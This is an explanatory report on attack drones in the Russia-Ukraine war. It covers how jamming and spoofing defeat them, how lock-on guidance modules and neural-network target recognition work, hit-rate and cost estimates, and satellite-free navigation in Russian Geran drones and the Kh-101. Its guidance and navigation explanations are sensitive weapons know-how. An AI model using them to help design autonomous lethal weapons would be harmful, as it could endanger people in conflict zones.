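# Onboard autonomy of attack drones in the Russia-Ukraine war and how little computing it needs

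## Why attack drones carry their own computers

An attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive charge to a target. Most attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap and usually have four propellers. A pilot steers each one by watching video from its camera. Both armies also use loitering munitions, which can circle an area before diving on a target, and long-range drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres to a location chosen before launch. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones account for 95% of all battlefield strikes, as Thomas reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

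Nearly all attack drones depend on radio, either for the pilot's commands or for satellite navigation, and both armies have become good at blocking these signals. One solution is to put a small computer on the drone that can handle part of the flight by itself. Russia and Ukraine have worked on this since at least mid-2023, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a survey by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank.

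Drones with AI features were rare in 2024. Ukraine built about 2 million drones that year, more than 1.5 million of them FPVs, and its forces began buying 10,000 with AI features, or one for every 200 built, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that production had reached 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In late November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers, winged drones and interceptors. The two figures are compatible, but both are approximate.

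The public numbers on Russia's drones come mostly from Ukraine, and they describe plans. The Ukrainian General Staff says that Russia intends to build more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, and Ukrainian intelligence told Bloomberg the figure was 7.3 million. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* reports both figures, along with Firsov's estimate. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, has warned that Russia plans to use 20 million drones against Ukraine in 2027 (Билык, 2026, *20 миллионов дронов*).

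It is much less clear how many of these millions of drones carry a substantial computer. In August 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry announced in *Smart weapons* that its forces were using more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making AI-enabled drones. The ministry also set a goal of equipping every front-line drone with this technology. But 70 is the number of products, and each might be installed on fifty drones or fifty thousand.

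### How a pilot loses a drone

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months of 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes how the pilot sits up to 10 kilometres from the target, wearing virtual-reality goggles. To save money, the drone has no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation sensors. The pilot finds the way by knowing the terrain and listening to a navigator, who watches the same video and often the pictures from a reconnaissance drone as well.

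The pilot relies on two radio links. One carries commands up to the drone, and the other carries video down on a separate channel. Losing either is usually enough to lose the drone, because the pilot needs the video to see where to steer and the command link to steer.

Jamming drowns a signal in stronger noise so that the receiver loses it. It works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot. In open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a pilot 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer 200 metres from it transmit at the same power, the noise reaches the drone's receiver 2,500 times stronger than the commands. This is why drones so often lose the pilot's signal at the very end of a flight. The common jammers that protect a vehicle or a trench in all directions have a radius of only 200 to 300 metres, according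 to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025). Directional jammers reach several kilometres, but their crews must know where the drone is coming from. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 250 metres in nine seconds, which is when the pilot most needs to steer it.

A small jammer beside the target has less effect on the video link, because the receiver is at the pilot's end. Even so, Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* calls video transmission an acute vulnerability for both armies, since nearly every FPV pilot steers by it. The same account reports that Russian units disrupt command links far more successfully with plain noise than with imitation signals meant to deceive the drone.

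Jajcay's statistics show that enemy jamming caused 31% of the team's sorties to fail. About another 3% failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least 3% because another drone was using the same channel. These figures cover one team over half a year and should not be read as rates for the whole front. Jajcay thinks the 31% could have been lower, since commanders sometimes ordered flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly running. Still, the figures show how much a force might gain if a drone could finish an attack without its pilot.

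Terrain can also break the radio link, even without enemy interference. FPV radio needs a fairly clear line between pilot and drone, and a drone diving at a target on the ground drops behind trees, houses and rises in the land. A target on the far side of a hill or a tall building may be out of reach. Jajcay describes a workaround in which the pilot flies the drone higher, points it at the target and relies on inertia to carry it there after the signal is lost. This may work against a large target, but it is poorly suited to hitting a small one such as a doorway.

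Signal delay is a smaller and less well documented problem. The radio signal covers 10 kilometres in about 33 millionths of a second, but compressing, relaying and unpacking the video takes longer. If the picture is a tenth of a second old, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour is almost 3 metres beyond where the pilot sees it, and a moving target has shifted too. The simple analogue video on most of the drones Jajcay flew adds little delay, while digital video and chains of relay aircraft add more. Drones steered through an optical fibre avoid both the jamming and most of the delay, but they must trail a cable.

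### Losing the satellites

Satellite navigation fails in a different way and for different drones. A GPS receiver transmits nothing and instead times the arrival of signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up. It needs at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. The signals are extremely faint after travelling that far, so a modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out over a wide area.

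A transmitter can also imitate the satellites' signals, which engineers call spoofing. The receiver accepts the false signals and calculates a wrong position. This can be worse for the drone than jamming, because the receiver reports the wrong position as usual and the autopilot steers by it. When a receiver is jammed, it reports that it has no position, and the autopilot can switch to another source, such as inertial sensors, whose errors grow with time.

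The FPV drones Jajcay flew had no satellite receiver, so jamming satellite navigation would not affect them. A long-range drone on a fixed route may have no pilot, but it is vulnerable if it relies on satellite navigation. "Resistant to jamming" can therefore mean that a drone can work without a radio link to its pilot or that it can navigate without satellites, and a drone with only one of these abilities may still fail when the other signal is jammed.

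### Three jobs for an onboard computer

The Ukrainian ministry describes three tasks for the software. In navigation, it compares the terrain below with stored maps to work out the aircraft's position without satellites. In target recognition, a neural network finds equipment and people in the camera image. In terminal guidance, the software locks onto a target during the approach and keeps steering towards it if the link to the pilot breaks.

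These abilities are distinct, and manufacturers sell them separately. According to CSIS, some Ukrainian firms each concentrate on one function and deliver it as a module, which consists of a chip, its software and sometimes a camera. The module is usually smaller than a bar of soap, and the same one can go on FPV drones of several sizes or on a ground vehicle.

A drone whose only autonomous function is navigation could fly 30 kilometres to a stretch of road without a satellite signal, but a pilot would then have to take over by video, find the target truck and fly the last part by hand. A jammer on the truck would probably protect it by cutting the pilot's link to the drone.

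If the drone has only target recognition, the pilot flies the whole route. Near the road, the software draws a box around a shape in the picture and labels it "truck", perhaps before a tired pilot would have noticed it. The software does nothing else, so the jammer can still cut the pilot's link to the drone.

If the drone has only terminal guidance, the pilot again flies the route and finds the truck unaided, then marks it in the image, a step called lock-on. The software then follows the marked patch from frame to frame and keeps steering the drone toward it, even if the jammer breaks the link.

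Software can track a patch of an image without containing any description of the target. According to ISW, the "machine vision" drones of 2023 to 2025 could hold an image of a moving target but could not tell one kind of target from another without a person. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locking onto an armoured vehicle and then swerving at the last minute into a pile of debris. ISW does not establish the cause, but software that only tracks is open to this kind of error because it has nothing to check the patch against once the patch has drifted.

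Accounts differ on how far away a drone can recognise a target. CSIS gives an average range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. ISW cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and who called the technology "raw". Camera quality may explain part of the difference, since the cheapest drones carry the worst cameras.

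### Who picks the target

Suppose the imagined drone has all three functions and finds three trucks on the road. Recognition has drawn a box around each truck, and terminal guidance can follow any of them. A person or a piece of software still has to pick one. This step is target selection, and the usual terms for human control are clearest when they refer only to it.

A human is *in the loop* when they select the target. When software selects the target, a human is *on the loop* if they are watching and can stop the attack, and *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene. The US Department of Defense, in the directive that CSIS quotes, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of it, because the supervisor can intervene but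 does not have to.

People in the field use these terms more loosely. According to CSIS, Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian sources often call any uncrewed system with a basic self-steering function "autonomous". CSIS itself uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean that operators can override the software, which is "human-on-the-loop" under the definitions above.

This difference matters in practice when the link is jammed, because a person on the loop needs a working link to supervise the drone. If a drone selects its own target under supervision and the link then fails, it either breaks off or continues unsupervised, and the designer has to decide beforehand which it will do. If the drone has only lock-on, a person chose the target, so a human was in the loop, but that person can no longer call off the attack after the link fails. The Ukrainian ministry says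 that a human operator makes the final decision on selection and engagement. This is a policy statement from a party to the war, and an outsider cannot easily check it by looking at a drone.

### What the computer runs

The software that recognises targets is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A camera frame is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The convolutional network, the most common type in image work, slides small grids of weights across the frame. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the results. A high sum marks a place where the picture resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer does the same with those sums, so it responds to arrangements of edges, and later layers respond to larger parts such as wheels or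 a turret. The network outputs a list of boxes in the frame, each with a class and a score for how well the contents match that class.

A network gets its weights through training. A program runs the network on images that people have labelled, measures how far the output is from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. Developers usually start from existing models, and CSIS found Ukrainian engineers building on open-source vision models. For military images, they can use Avengers Labs, a ministry platform with 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield. A drone maker can train on just the part of this data that matches its drone's camera and flying height. The ministry's team found that several small specialised networks were much more accurate on drone footage than one large general one. Small networks can also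 run on a cheap chip.

Inference means running the trained network once for each frame the drone analyses. The weights stay fixed, so the drone generally learns nothing in flight. If the enemy starts covering trucks with a new kind of netting, someone has to retrain the network on the ground and load the new version.

Training compute is measured as an amount, while inference chips are rated by speed. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. Most compute thresholds in AI regulation are based on this total. Manufacturers rate inference chips in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. A small network that needs 10 billion operations per frame would need 300 billion operations per second, or 0.3 TOPS, to process 30 frames a second. In practice the chip needs a higher rating than that, because the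 rating is a peak that real programs seldom reach. The rating also usually refers to operations on small whole numbers, which are easier for a chip than the decimal arithmetic used in training, so a TOPS figure does not convert directly into FLOP per second.

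## A Ukrainian lock-on module: the TFL-1

The TFL-1 is a terminal-guidance module for FPV drones. It combines a camera with a small computer board and replaces the drone's ordinary front camera. Its maker is The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded in 2023 after years of selling internet-connected pet cameras. He started a sister firm, Odd Systems, at about the same time to make thermal cameras. On 1 December 2026 he announced that the two companies were merging under The Fourth Law's name, as Stanislavova reported in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (2026).

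The software takes over only for the last few hundred metres, after the pilot has marked a target. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Azhnyuk describes the technology as simple image-recognition tools, very different from the AI that runs in data centres.

### From the pilot's mark to the target

The Fourth Law demonstrated the module to CSIS on an ordinary analogue video feed, which has poor resolution but is cheap and reliable. Part of the picture was enlarged to help the pilot search. When the pilot found a moving truck there and flipped a switch, a red square appeared around the truck and the onboard software began flying the drone.

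In October 2026 an NPR reporter watched the same thing at a test site outside Kyiv, with a drone that carried no explosive. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. After a red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew to the car by itself.

According to CSIS, after lock-on one algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. A separate neural network keeps refining the target's outline.

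In its simplest form, following a target takes very little computing. The program stores the marked patch of the image and looks for the best match nearby in the next frame. Suppose the patch is 32 pixels square and the program tries every position within 20 pixels in each direction, or 1,681 positions. This takes about 1.7 million multiplications per frame, or 52 million a second at 30 frames a second. A small recognition network might need 10 billion operations per frame, nearly 6,000 times as many. The TFL-1's tracker may well be more elaborate, but tracking by its nature needs little computing.

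It is also fragile, because the target's appearance changes during the approach. In a picture 720 pixels wide that covers 90 degrees, a 7-metre truck is about 5 pixels long at 500 metres and 50 pixels long at 50 metres, so the program has to keep replacing its stored patch with a newer one. Each replacement can take in a little of the road or the hedge, and after enough replacements the patch may no longer be on the truck.

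A neural network can limit this drift because it has learned what vehicles generally look like, so it can find the truck's edges from scratch. The head of The Fourth Law's test team, call sign Stab, told NPR that the network learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. The pilot can choose how much to rely on the network. *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, Velhan's summary of a Le Monde report, lists a green mode for manual tracking, a red one for AI targeting and a blue one with an enhanced network for armoured targets.

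The program that flies the drone starts from the target's position in the picture. In the 720-pixel picture above, each side edge is 45 degrees from the centre, so a target 40 pixels right of centre is about 6 degrees right of where the camera is pointing. The program turns the drone right, more sharply for larger offsets, and corrects its height in the same way. It repeats this with the new offset in each frame.

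This works without measuring the distance to the target. If the drone flew straight on with an error of 6 degrees, it would miss by about 44 metres from 400 metres away, but by only about 4 metres from 40 metres away. Between those two points, the software has time to make several hundred corrections.

Real flight is harder than this because a quadcopter tilts to accelerate and its camera tilts with it, so a parked truck appears to move in the picture. If a vehicle is driving across the drone's path, a drone that always points at the vehicle's present position falls behind, so the software has to aim ahead of the vehicle, as a human pilot would. Azhnyuk has said that for drones that intercept other drones, control is harder than detection and tracking, and gets harder as speeds rise, according to a profile of the company by the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

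The camera, the computer and the motors are all on the drone, so after lock-on the attack no longer depends on the radio. If the pilot marks the target from 400 or 500 metres away, the software is already steering when the drone comes within the 200 to 300 metre range of common jammers. At 80 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in about 22 seconds. It can also continue the attack if a hill blocks the signal, as long as the target stays in the camera's view. Once the link is lost, however, the pilot can no longer adjust the aim or call off the attack.

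Onboard steering also removes the signal delay, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A drone at 80 kilometres an hour flies 44 to 67 metres in that time. The delay seems too long for a direct analogue link. CSIS does not break the figure down, but it may come from flights with digital video or relays.

Lock-on doesn't help if a jammer cuts the link several kilometres out, before the pilot has seen a target. For this case, the TFL-1 has a cruise mode that keeps the drone on its trajectory until the pilot regains control, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. This gets the drone through a patch of jamming, but the pilot still needs the video back to mark a target.

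### The VGI-9 and ZIR modules

Other Ukrainian firms sell similar modules. Drone manufacturers told CSIS that one of these, the VGI-9, is one of the most widely used targeting systems. It can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, and the pilot can adjust the drone's path with the stick while the link lasts. It also has a cruise mode. Its targeting function works only if someone enters a PIN before the mission, which makes a captured drone less useful. Russian drones such as the Molniya have lock-on guidance too.

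ZIR, from the company ZIR System, automates part of the search for targets. Its neural network finds possible targets in the picture and sorts them into classes, which include infantry, trucks, artillery and tanks, but also civilian cars and minivans. Telling civilian cars from military trucks could help a pilot either spare the cars or hit them, and the list of classes is not enough to determine which.

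The company told CSIS that ZIR locks on from 1 kilometre away, can operate by itself over up to 3 kilometres, and hits within about 90 centimetres of its aim, with targets moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. Although ZIR is small, adapting it to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month. ZIR System also wants its software to search a given zone and attack what it finds there, without the pilot selecting the target.

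### Price and adoption

The TFL-1 costs between 50 and 100 dollars, according to CSIS and Velhan. Complete drones that include it cost about 450 to 480 dollars. In September 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy began mass production of a 10-inch FPV with the module for 18,500 hryvnias. Hubina (2025), in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, converts this to 382 dollars, but the exchange rate elsewhere in the article gives about 448, as does the trade publication DroneXL. The Fourth Law's own drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, sold for 20,500 hryvnias, or 480 dollars, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

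When the company launched the module in July 2025, it said the module added 10 to 20% to the cost of a drone, as Hubina reported in *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). The company has since settled on an estimate of about 10%. On a 400-dollar drone, 50 dollars would be 12.5% and 100 dollars would be 25%. But the manufacturer saves the price of the camera that the module replaces, so 10 to 20% is plausible.

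Most accounts give a working distance of 400 to 500 metres, and NPR still reported 500 metres in October 2026. The Fourth Law and the manufacturer TAF Industries say the pilot of a newer drone they jointly developed, the Kolibri 10 Advance, can mark a target from up to 1,000 metres away, according to DroneXL. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) reports that the Kolibri passed codification in July 2026, the formal step that lets Ukraine's forces buy a weapon through state channels.

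The module has spread quickly. Pilots of the 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade began using it in March 2025. Velhan counts around 20 brigades using it, Ukraine's Arms Monitor counts more than 30 formations, and Stanislavova counts more than 70 units in December 2026. Stanislavova also reports that the two merged firms have supplied about 200 drone manufacturers, but this figure covers cameras as well as guidance modules.

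DroneXL, citing The Defender, reports that Ukrainian factories fit TFL modules to tens of thousands of drones every month, which is the best public figure. Firsov estimates 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, or about 700,000 a month. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, the company's modules are on 3 to 13% of FPV drones.

In September 2025 Azhnyuk expected most front-line drones to have similar systems within six to nine months, or by June 2026. Other firms' modules add to the 3 to 13%, and nobody has published a total. DroneXL describes last-mile targeting as already standard across the FPV fleet by October 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's announcement in August 2026, when it still described AI on every front-line drone as a goal. The merged company says demand exceeds what it can make.

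### The company's staged plan

Terminal guidance is the first of five stages in The Fourth Law's published plan. The second is autonomous bombing, in which the drone drops its charge and flies home instead of crashing into the target. The third is software that searches for targets and attacks them, the fourth is navigation without satellites, and the fifth is automatic take-off and landing.

The company launched its bombing module, the TFL-2, in 2025. A person still designates the target. The module then tracks it, uses the drone's speed, height and the wind to calculate when to release the charge, and hands control back to the pilot for the return flight. Reusing the drone could change the economics of a strike more than a better hit rate does.

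The first module was designed for quadcopters, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported that it could not yet be used on winged drones. By December 2026, according to Stanislavova, the company's software also ran on interceptors, bombers, and mid-range and deep-strike drones. Mid-range and deep-strike drones usually have wings, so the company has probably solved at least part of this problem.

There is no sign that the search-and-attack stage is in service. Azhnyuk told NPR that the technology can choose a target autonomously, but Stab said that humans make that choice on the company's drones. DroneXL also reports that a person finds and commits to every target of the Kolibri. The company told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that AI would reduce operators' workload over the next two to three years without replacing them, and might fly certain standard missions alone within five to ten years.

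### Do the drones hit more often?

Autonomous guidance almost certainly makes strikes more likely to succeed, but the size of the gain cannot be determined from the public numbers. The most quoted figures come from CSIS, whose interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that strikes succeed 10 to 20% of the time without autonomous guidance and 70 to 80% of the time with it. CSIS summarises this as three to four times more likely to succeed, but its ranges imply a larger gain, between 3.5 times (from 20% to 70%) and 8 times (from 10% to 80%).

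The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without any guidance, so for them a rate of 70 to 80% would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. The module may therefore help average pilots most. That would fit what CSIS heard about training, which is that soldiers learn the autonomous functions in less than a day but take far longer to master flying an FPV by hand.

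The Fourth Law claims that its module makes missions two to four times as successful. Starting from 15%, this would give a success rate of 30 to 60%, which is lower than the 70 to 80% in the interviews, even though the company has an interest in claiming a high number.

Jajcay's record of failed sorties allows a rough check of the rise from 15 to 75%. Jamming and crowded channels made about 37% of that team's flights fail. Turning all of those failures into hits would have raised the success rate by 37 percentage points, 23 short of the 60 needed. If 15% of flights hit and 37% fail in this way, the other 48% fail for other reasons, such as a pilot missing a moving vehicle or losing the signal behind a hill. The module would also have to turn about half of those failures into hits, which is possible, since it helps with both problems.

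Only two results for the TFL-1 include a number of flights, and both are in Velhan. In a front-line unit's trial, the first 10 launches all hit their targets, including some in places radio did not reach, and the unit ordered 30 more modules. The 412th Nemesis Brigade bought 100, and one of its pilots, call sign Jazz, said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. If the true rate were 69%, ten hits in a row would still happen in about one in 40 such trials (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025). The trial is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 69 to 100%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. Ten hits in 20 are compatible with anything from 27 to 73%.

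The drones' true hit rate is probably lower in combat than in trials, most likely because combat is harder. If the rate were the same in both, all ten misses would have fallen among the combat flights by chance less than 1% of the time. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports a combat hit rate of around 80% for the Lupynis but gives no source or number of flights, so that figure isn't conclusive.

Part of the disagreement may come from whether people measure hits per lock-on or per launch. Suppose that of 100 drones launched, 40 crash or lose their link before the pilot can mark a target. The other 60 lock on, and 48 of them hit. The hit rate is 80% of lock-ons but 48% of launches. Sellers of guidance modules have reason to use the first number, while a brigade that has to replace the drones will care about the second. People who publish hit rates seldom specify which one they mean, or whether a "success"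 is a hit or a destroyed target.

The targets also differ. The module will look worse than it is if a unit saves its few guided drones for distant or heavily jammed targets, and better than it is if the unit uses them on large vehicles in the open. The 58th Brigade's commander, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, said the system shows its value most in "special missions", which suggests it is saved for the harder targets.

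A comparison would answer the question if the same crews flew similar missions with the guidance switched on or off at random, and someone outside the company recorded every launch. No such test is public. Ukraine does check hits, because units earn points for confirmed strikes that they can spend on equipment, and they earn extra points if the drone has a TFL-1, according to Hubina. But the confirmed hits don't show how many drones missed, and the extra points give crews a reason to credit hits to the module.

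### What a hit costs

At the 15% hit rate without the module, a hit takes about 6.7 drones on average, and at the 75% rate with it, about 1.3. If a plain drone costs 400 dollars, a hit without the module costs about 2,670 dollars. With the module, the drone costs 440 to 480 dollars and a hit costs about 590 to 640.

The module would pay for itself with a much smaller gain in hit rate than this. If it adds 20% to the drone's price, it breaks even when the hit rate rises by a fifth, for example from 15% to 18%. The table assumes a 400-dollar drone and the full 20% increase.

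| Hit rate without module | Hit rate with module | Cost per hit without | Cost per hit with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (middle of the range in the interviews) | 75% (middle of the range in the interviews) | $2,670 | $640 |
| 15% | 30% (the company's lowest claim, a doubling) | $2,670 | $1,600 |
| 40% (a skilled pilot) | 50% (the Nemesis Brigade's first strikes) | $1,000 | $960 |

DroneXL does a similar calculation using only the company's claims and finds that each hit becomes 40 to 70% cheaper. Under the most sceptical reading of the evidence, in the last row of the table, the saving nearly disappears. But the calculation leaves out the explosive charge and the crew's time and risk, all of which increase with every extra flight. For an army short of skilled pilots, these may matter more than the price of the drone.

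### Where the guidance falls short

Ukrainian operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", according to CSIS, meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or the trench but not a chosen point on it. The Fourth Law says its system flies to the centre of the target, which is seldom the weakest part of an armoured vehicle. A hit may therefore disable a tank without destroying it, which is another reason why hit rates can overstate how effective the drones are. A pilot who still has a link can do better by correcting the aim.

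The software also depends on what the camera can see. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the picture, and jamming-proof steering is useless if the target isn't visible. Thermal cameras help at night but raise the price.

An engineer quoted by Velhan, call sign Tony, called reliable AI guidance "extremely difficult" to achieve, especially for recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics. Soldiers are hard to recognise at a distance because they appear so small. In the 720-pixel picture described earlier, a person standing 400 metres away is less than 2 pixels tall. A narrower lens or a finer sensor would put more pixels on the target, but a narrower view makes it easier to lose the target and a finer sensor costs more. The merged company plans to design its cameras to suit the guidance software more closely.

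Soldiers who have spoken publicly about such systems are mostly enthusiastic. In March 2026, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), members of the Khartiia Brigade described the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. They said it can pick out a specific target, lock on and finish the attack with or without a pilot, even under jamming. In October, Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* quoted praise for AI that spots a target from a kilometre away, when the person watching may not see it, and puts a square around it. Both descriptions are of systems that do more than follow a target a pilot has marked, and neither includes a count of hits and misses.

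A pilot of the 58th Brigade, call sign Mex, gave a more specific account in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025). Mex had attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." The brigade had been flying with the TFL-1 since March 2025, so Mex may have used it in this strike. If Mex is right, the hit rate against that target without guidance was close to zero, and an average over all targets does not show cases like this.

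## Navigation without satellites: from the Kh-101 missile to the Geran drone

Lock-on only helps once the target is in the camera's view. A bridge or refinery 1,000 kilometres away stays at known coordinates, but a drone attacking it has to track its own position for two hours or more, and jammers may block satellite signals for much of that time.

Russia's Geran drones are the best-documented example. The first models were copies of the Iranian Shahed with piston engines. The newest, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, have jet engines and fly at 450 kilometres an hour or more. Hoffmann (2026), in *Cheap, Fast, and Mass-Produced*, classes them as low-cost cruise missiles, a new tier between slow drones and expensive missiles. Loh (2026) reports in Business Insider that jet drones carried out 3,500 strikes on Ukraine in September 2026. The Russian state outlet InoSMI published a translation of the article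 under the title *"Сусанин" напугал Украину*.

### How position errors grow

Without satellites, a long-range drone relies on inertial navigation. Its sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and the computer adds these up from the launch point. Small measurement errors accumulate, so the calculated position drifts from the true one. According to Nordsint's *Geraniums in bloom* (2026), the Geran's drift builds up over hours of flight and has to be corrected with satellite fixes. To keep receiving them, Gerans carry special antennas with up to 16 elements, enough to resist jamming from 15 sources at once. In May 2026 Nordsint considered a Geran without such an antenna essentially unable to strike precisely. Since then Russia has added other ways to limit the drift.

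The simplest aid to navigation without satellites is a compass. Militarnyi's *New MOKH Module for Autonomous Navigation Appears in Geran Drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence has been finding a new unit called MOKH in Gerans since late summer 2026. The unit contains an American magnetometer and reduces the drift of the gyroscopes, according to h.ua's *Росія розробляє оптичну та магнітну навігацію для дронів* (2026). Gyroscopes measure only how fast the drone turns, so heading errors add up. The magnetometer limits these errors by measuring the direction of the Earth's magnetic field afresh each time. A heading error of one degree takes a drone 1.7 kilometres off course for every 100 kilometres it flies.

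A compass gives only a direction, but the magnetic field also varies slightly from place to place. The cameras are already in use, and Russia is also studying whether a drone could find its position from this variation, according to Stanovych (2026) in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*. This would take a large amount of magnetometer data.

### Measuring movement with a camera

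A camera can help with navigation in two ways. The first is visual odometry, in which software measures how far the ground has shifted from one frame to the next. Martinez, a University of Costa Rica researcher who tested the method on a rover, describes it as calculating position by adding up motion over time.

Suppose a drone flies at a height of 1,000 metres with a camera that points straight down and has a 90-degree field of view. The picture shows 2,000 metres of ground from side to side, so if it is 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 2 metres. At 450 kilometres an hour and ten frames a second, the drone moves 12.5 metres between frames, and the ground shifts by about 6 pixels in the picture. The software finds this shift, converts it into metres and adds it to the last position.

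Random errors partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of frames. If each measurement is off by a metre in a random direction, the position will be off by about 170 metres after 360 kilometres, or 28,800 frames. Consistent errors are much worse. If the drone is 1,010 metres above the ground but the software assumes 1,000, every movement comes out 1% too short, and after 360 kilometres the position is wrong by 3.6 kilometres.

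Height also reduces the detail in the image. At 6,000 metres, each pixel of the same camera would cover 12 metres, which is wider than most roads. Skydio, an American drone maker whose reconnaissance drones Ukraine uses, told CSIS that its visual odometry at first worked only below 30 metres because from higher up the camera could make out too few distinct features on the ground. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres.

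Visual odometry is therefore best suited to short distances. ZIR System tested its optical navigation on a flight of about 5 kilometres, and the drone returned to its starting point without GPS. Over that distance, a 1% error is only 50 metres. The method can run on small computers. *An embedded visual inertial navigation system for mobile platforms* (Evans et al., 2025) describes a ground rover that combines a camera with inertial sensors and uses a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer the size of a credit card. A rover moves far more slowly than a jet drone, but it performs the same kind of task.

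### Comparing the ground with a map

The second way is terrain matching. Before launch, someone loads the drone with georeferenced images of the ground, in which every pixel has known coordinates. In flight, the software adjusts the camera picture for the drone's height, heading and tilt, then slides it across the stored image to find the best fit. The coordinates of that spot give the drone's position. The error of this fix doesn't depend on how far the drone has flown, so each successful match removes the drift that has built up.

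The table shows a 400-kilometre flight in which the drift is 1% of the distance flown since the last fix. The drone makes one match, accurate to 20 metres, at the halfway point.

| Distance flown | Error without matching | Error with one match at 200 km |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1,000 m | 1,000 m |
| 200 km, before the match | 2,000 m | 2,000 m |
| 200 km, after the match | 2,000 m | 20 m |
| 300 km | 3,000 m | 1,020 m |
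| 400 km | 4,000 m | 2,020 m |

The error at the target depends almost entirely on the distance flown since the last match. One match halves the final error from 4 kilometres to 2, which is still too much to hit a bridge. A match 2 kilometres before the target would cut the error to about 40 metres.

Drift also makes each match harder. If the drone's position is uncertain by 500 metres in each direction, the software has to search a square 1 kilometre on each side. If it is uncertain by 2 kilometres, the search area is 16 times as large and more likely to contain several places that look alike. This is a good reason to combine navigation methods.

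The American company Shield AI takes this furthest. Its software calculates the position, orientation and speed that best fit the camera, GPS and inertial measurements together. In 2024 its V-BAT reconnaissance drone passed a test in Ukraine with seven jammers running. On a later mission it flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, according to CSIS.

### From the Tomahawk to the Raspberry Pi

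Terrain matching is much older than the neural networks now used to recognise targets. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles carried the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), which compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, and AIN, a technology news outlet, trace the technology from DSMAC to Russia's current drones in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026).

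Tomahawks also used TERCOM, which compares the rise and fall of the terrain with a stored elevation map. *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia’s Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) explains that TERCOM copes better with darkness and bad weather, while image matching works better over cities and flat land. In much of Ukraine, missiles and drones fly over flat land.

Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile has an image-matching system called Otblesk-U. Molfar and AIN report that the missile's control system, which processes data from Otblesk-U and the other navigation sensors, uses an Intel i386 processor at about 25 megahertz. Intel introduced this chip in 1985. The unit has 32 megabytes of flash memory, or possibly 32 megabits ("Mb" could mean either), and weighs about 20 kilograms.

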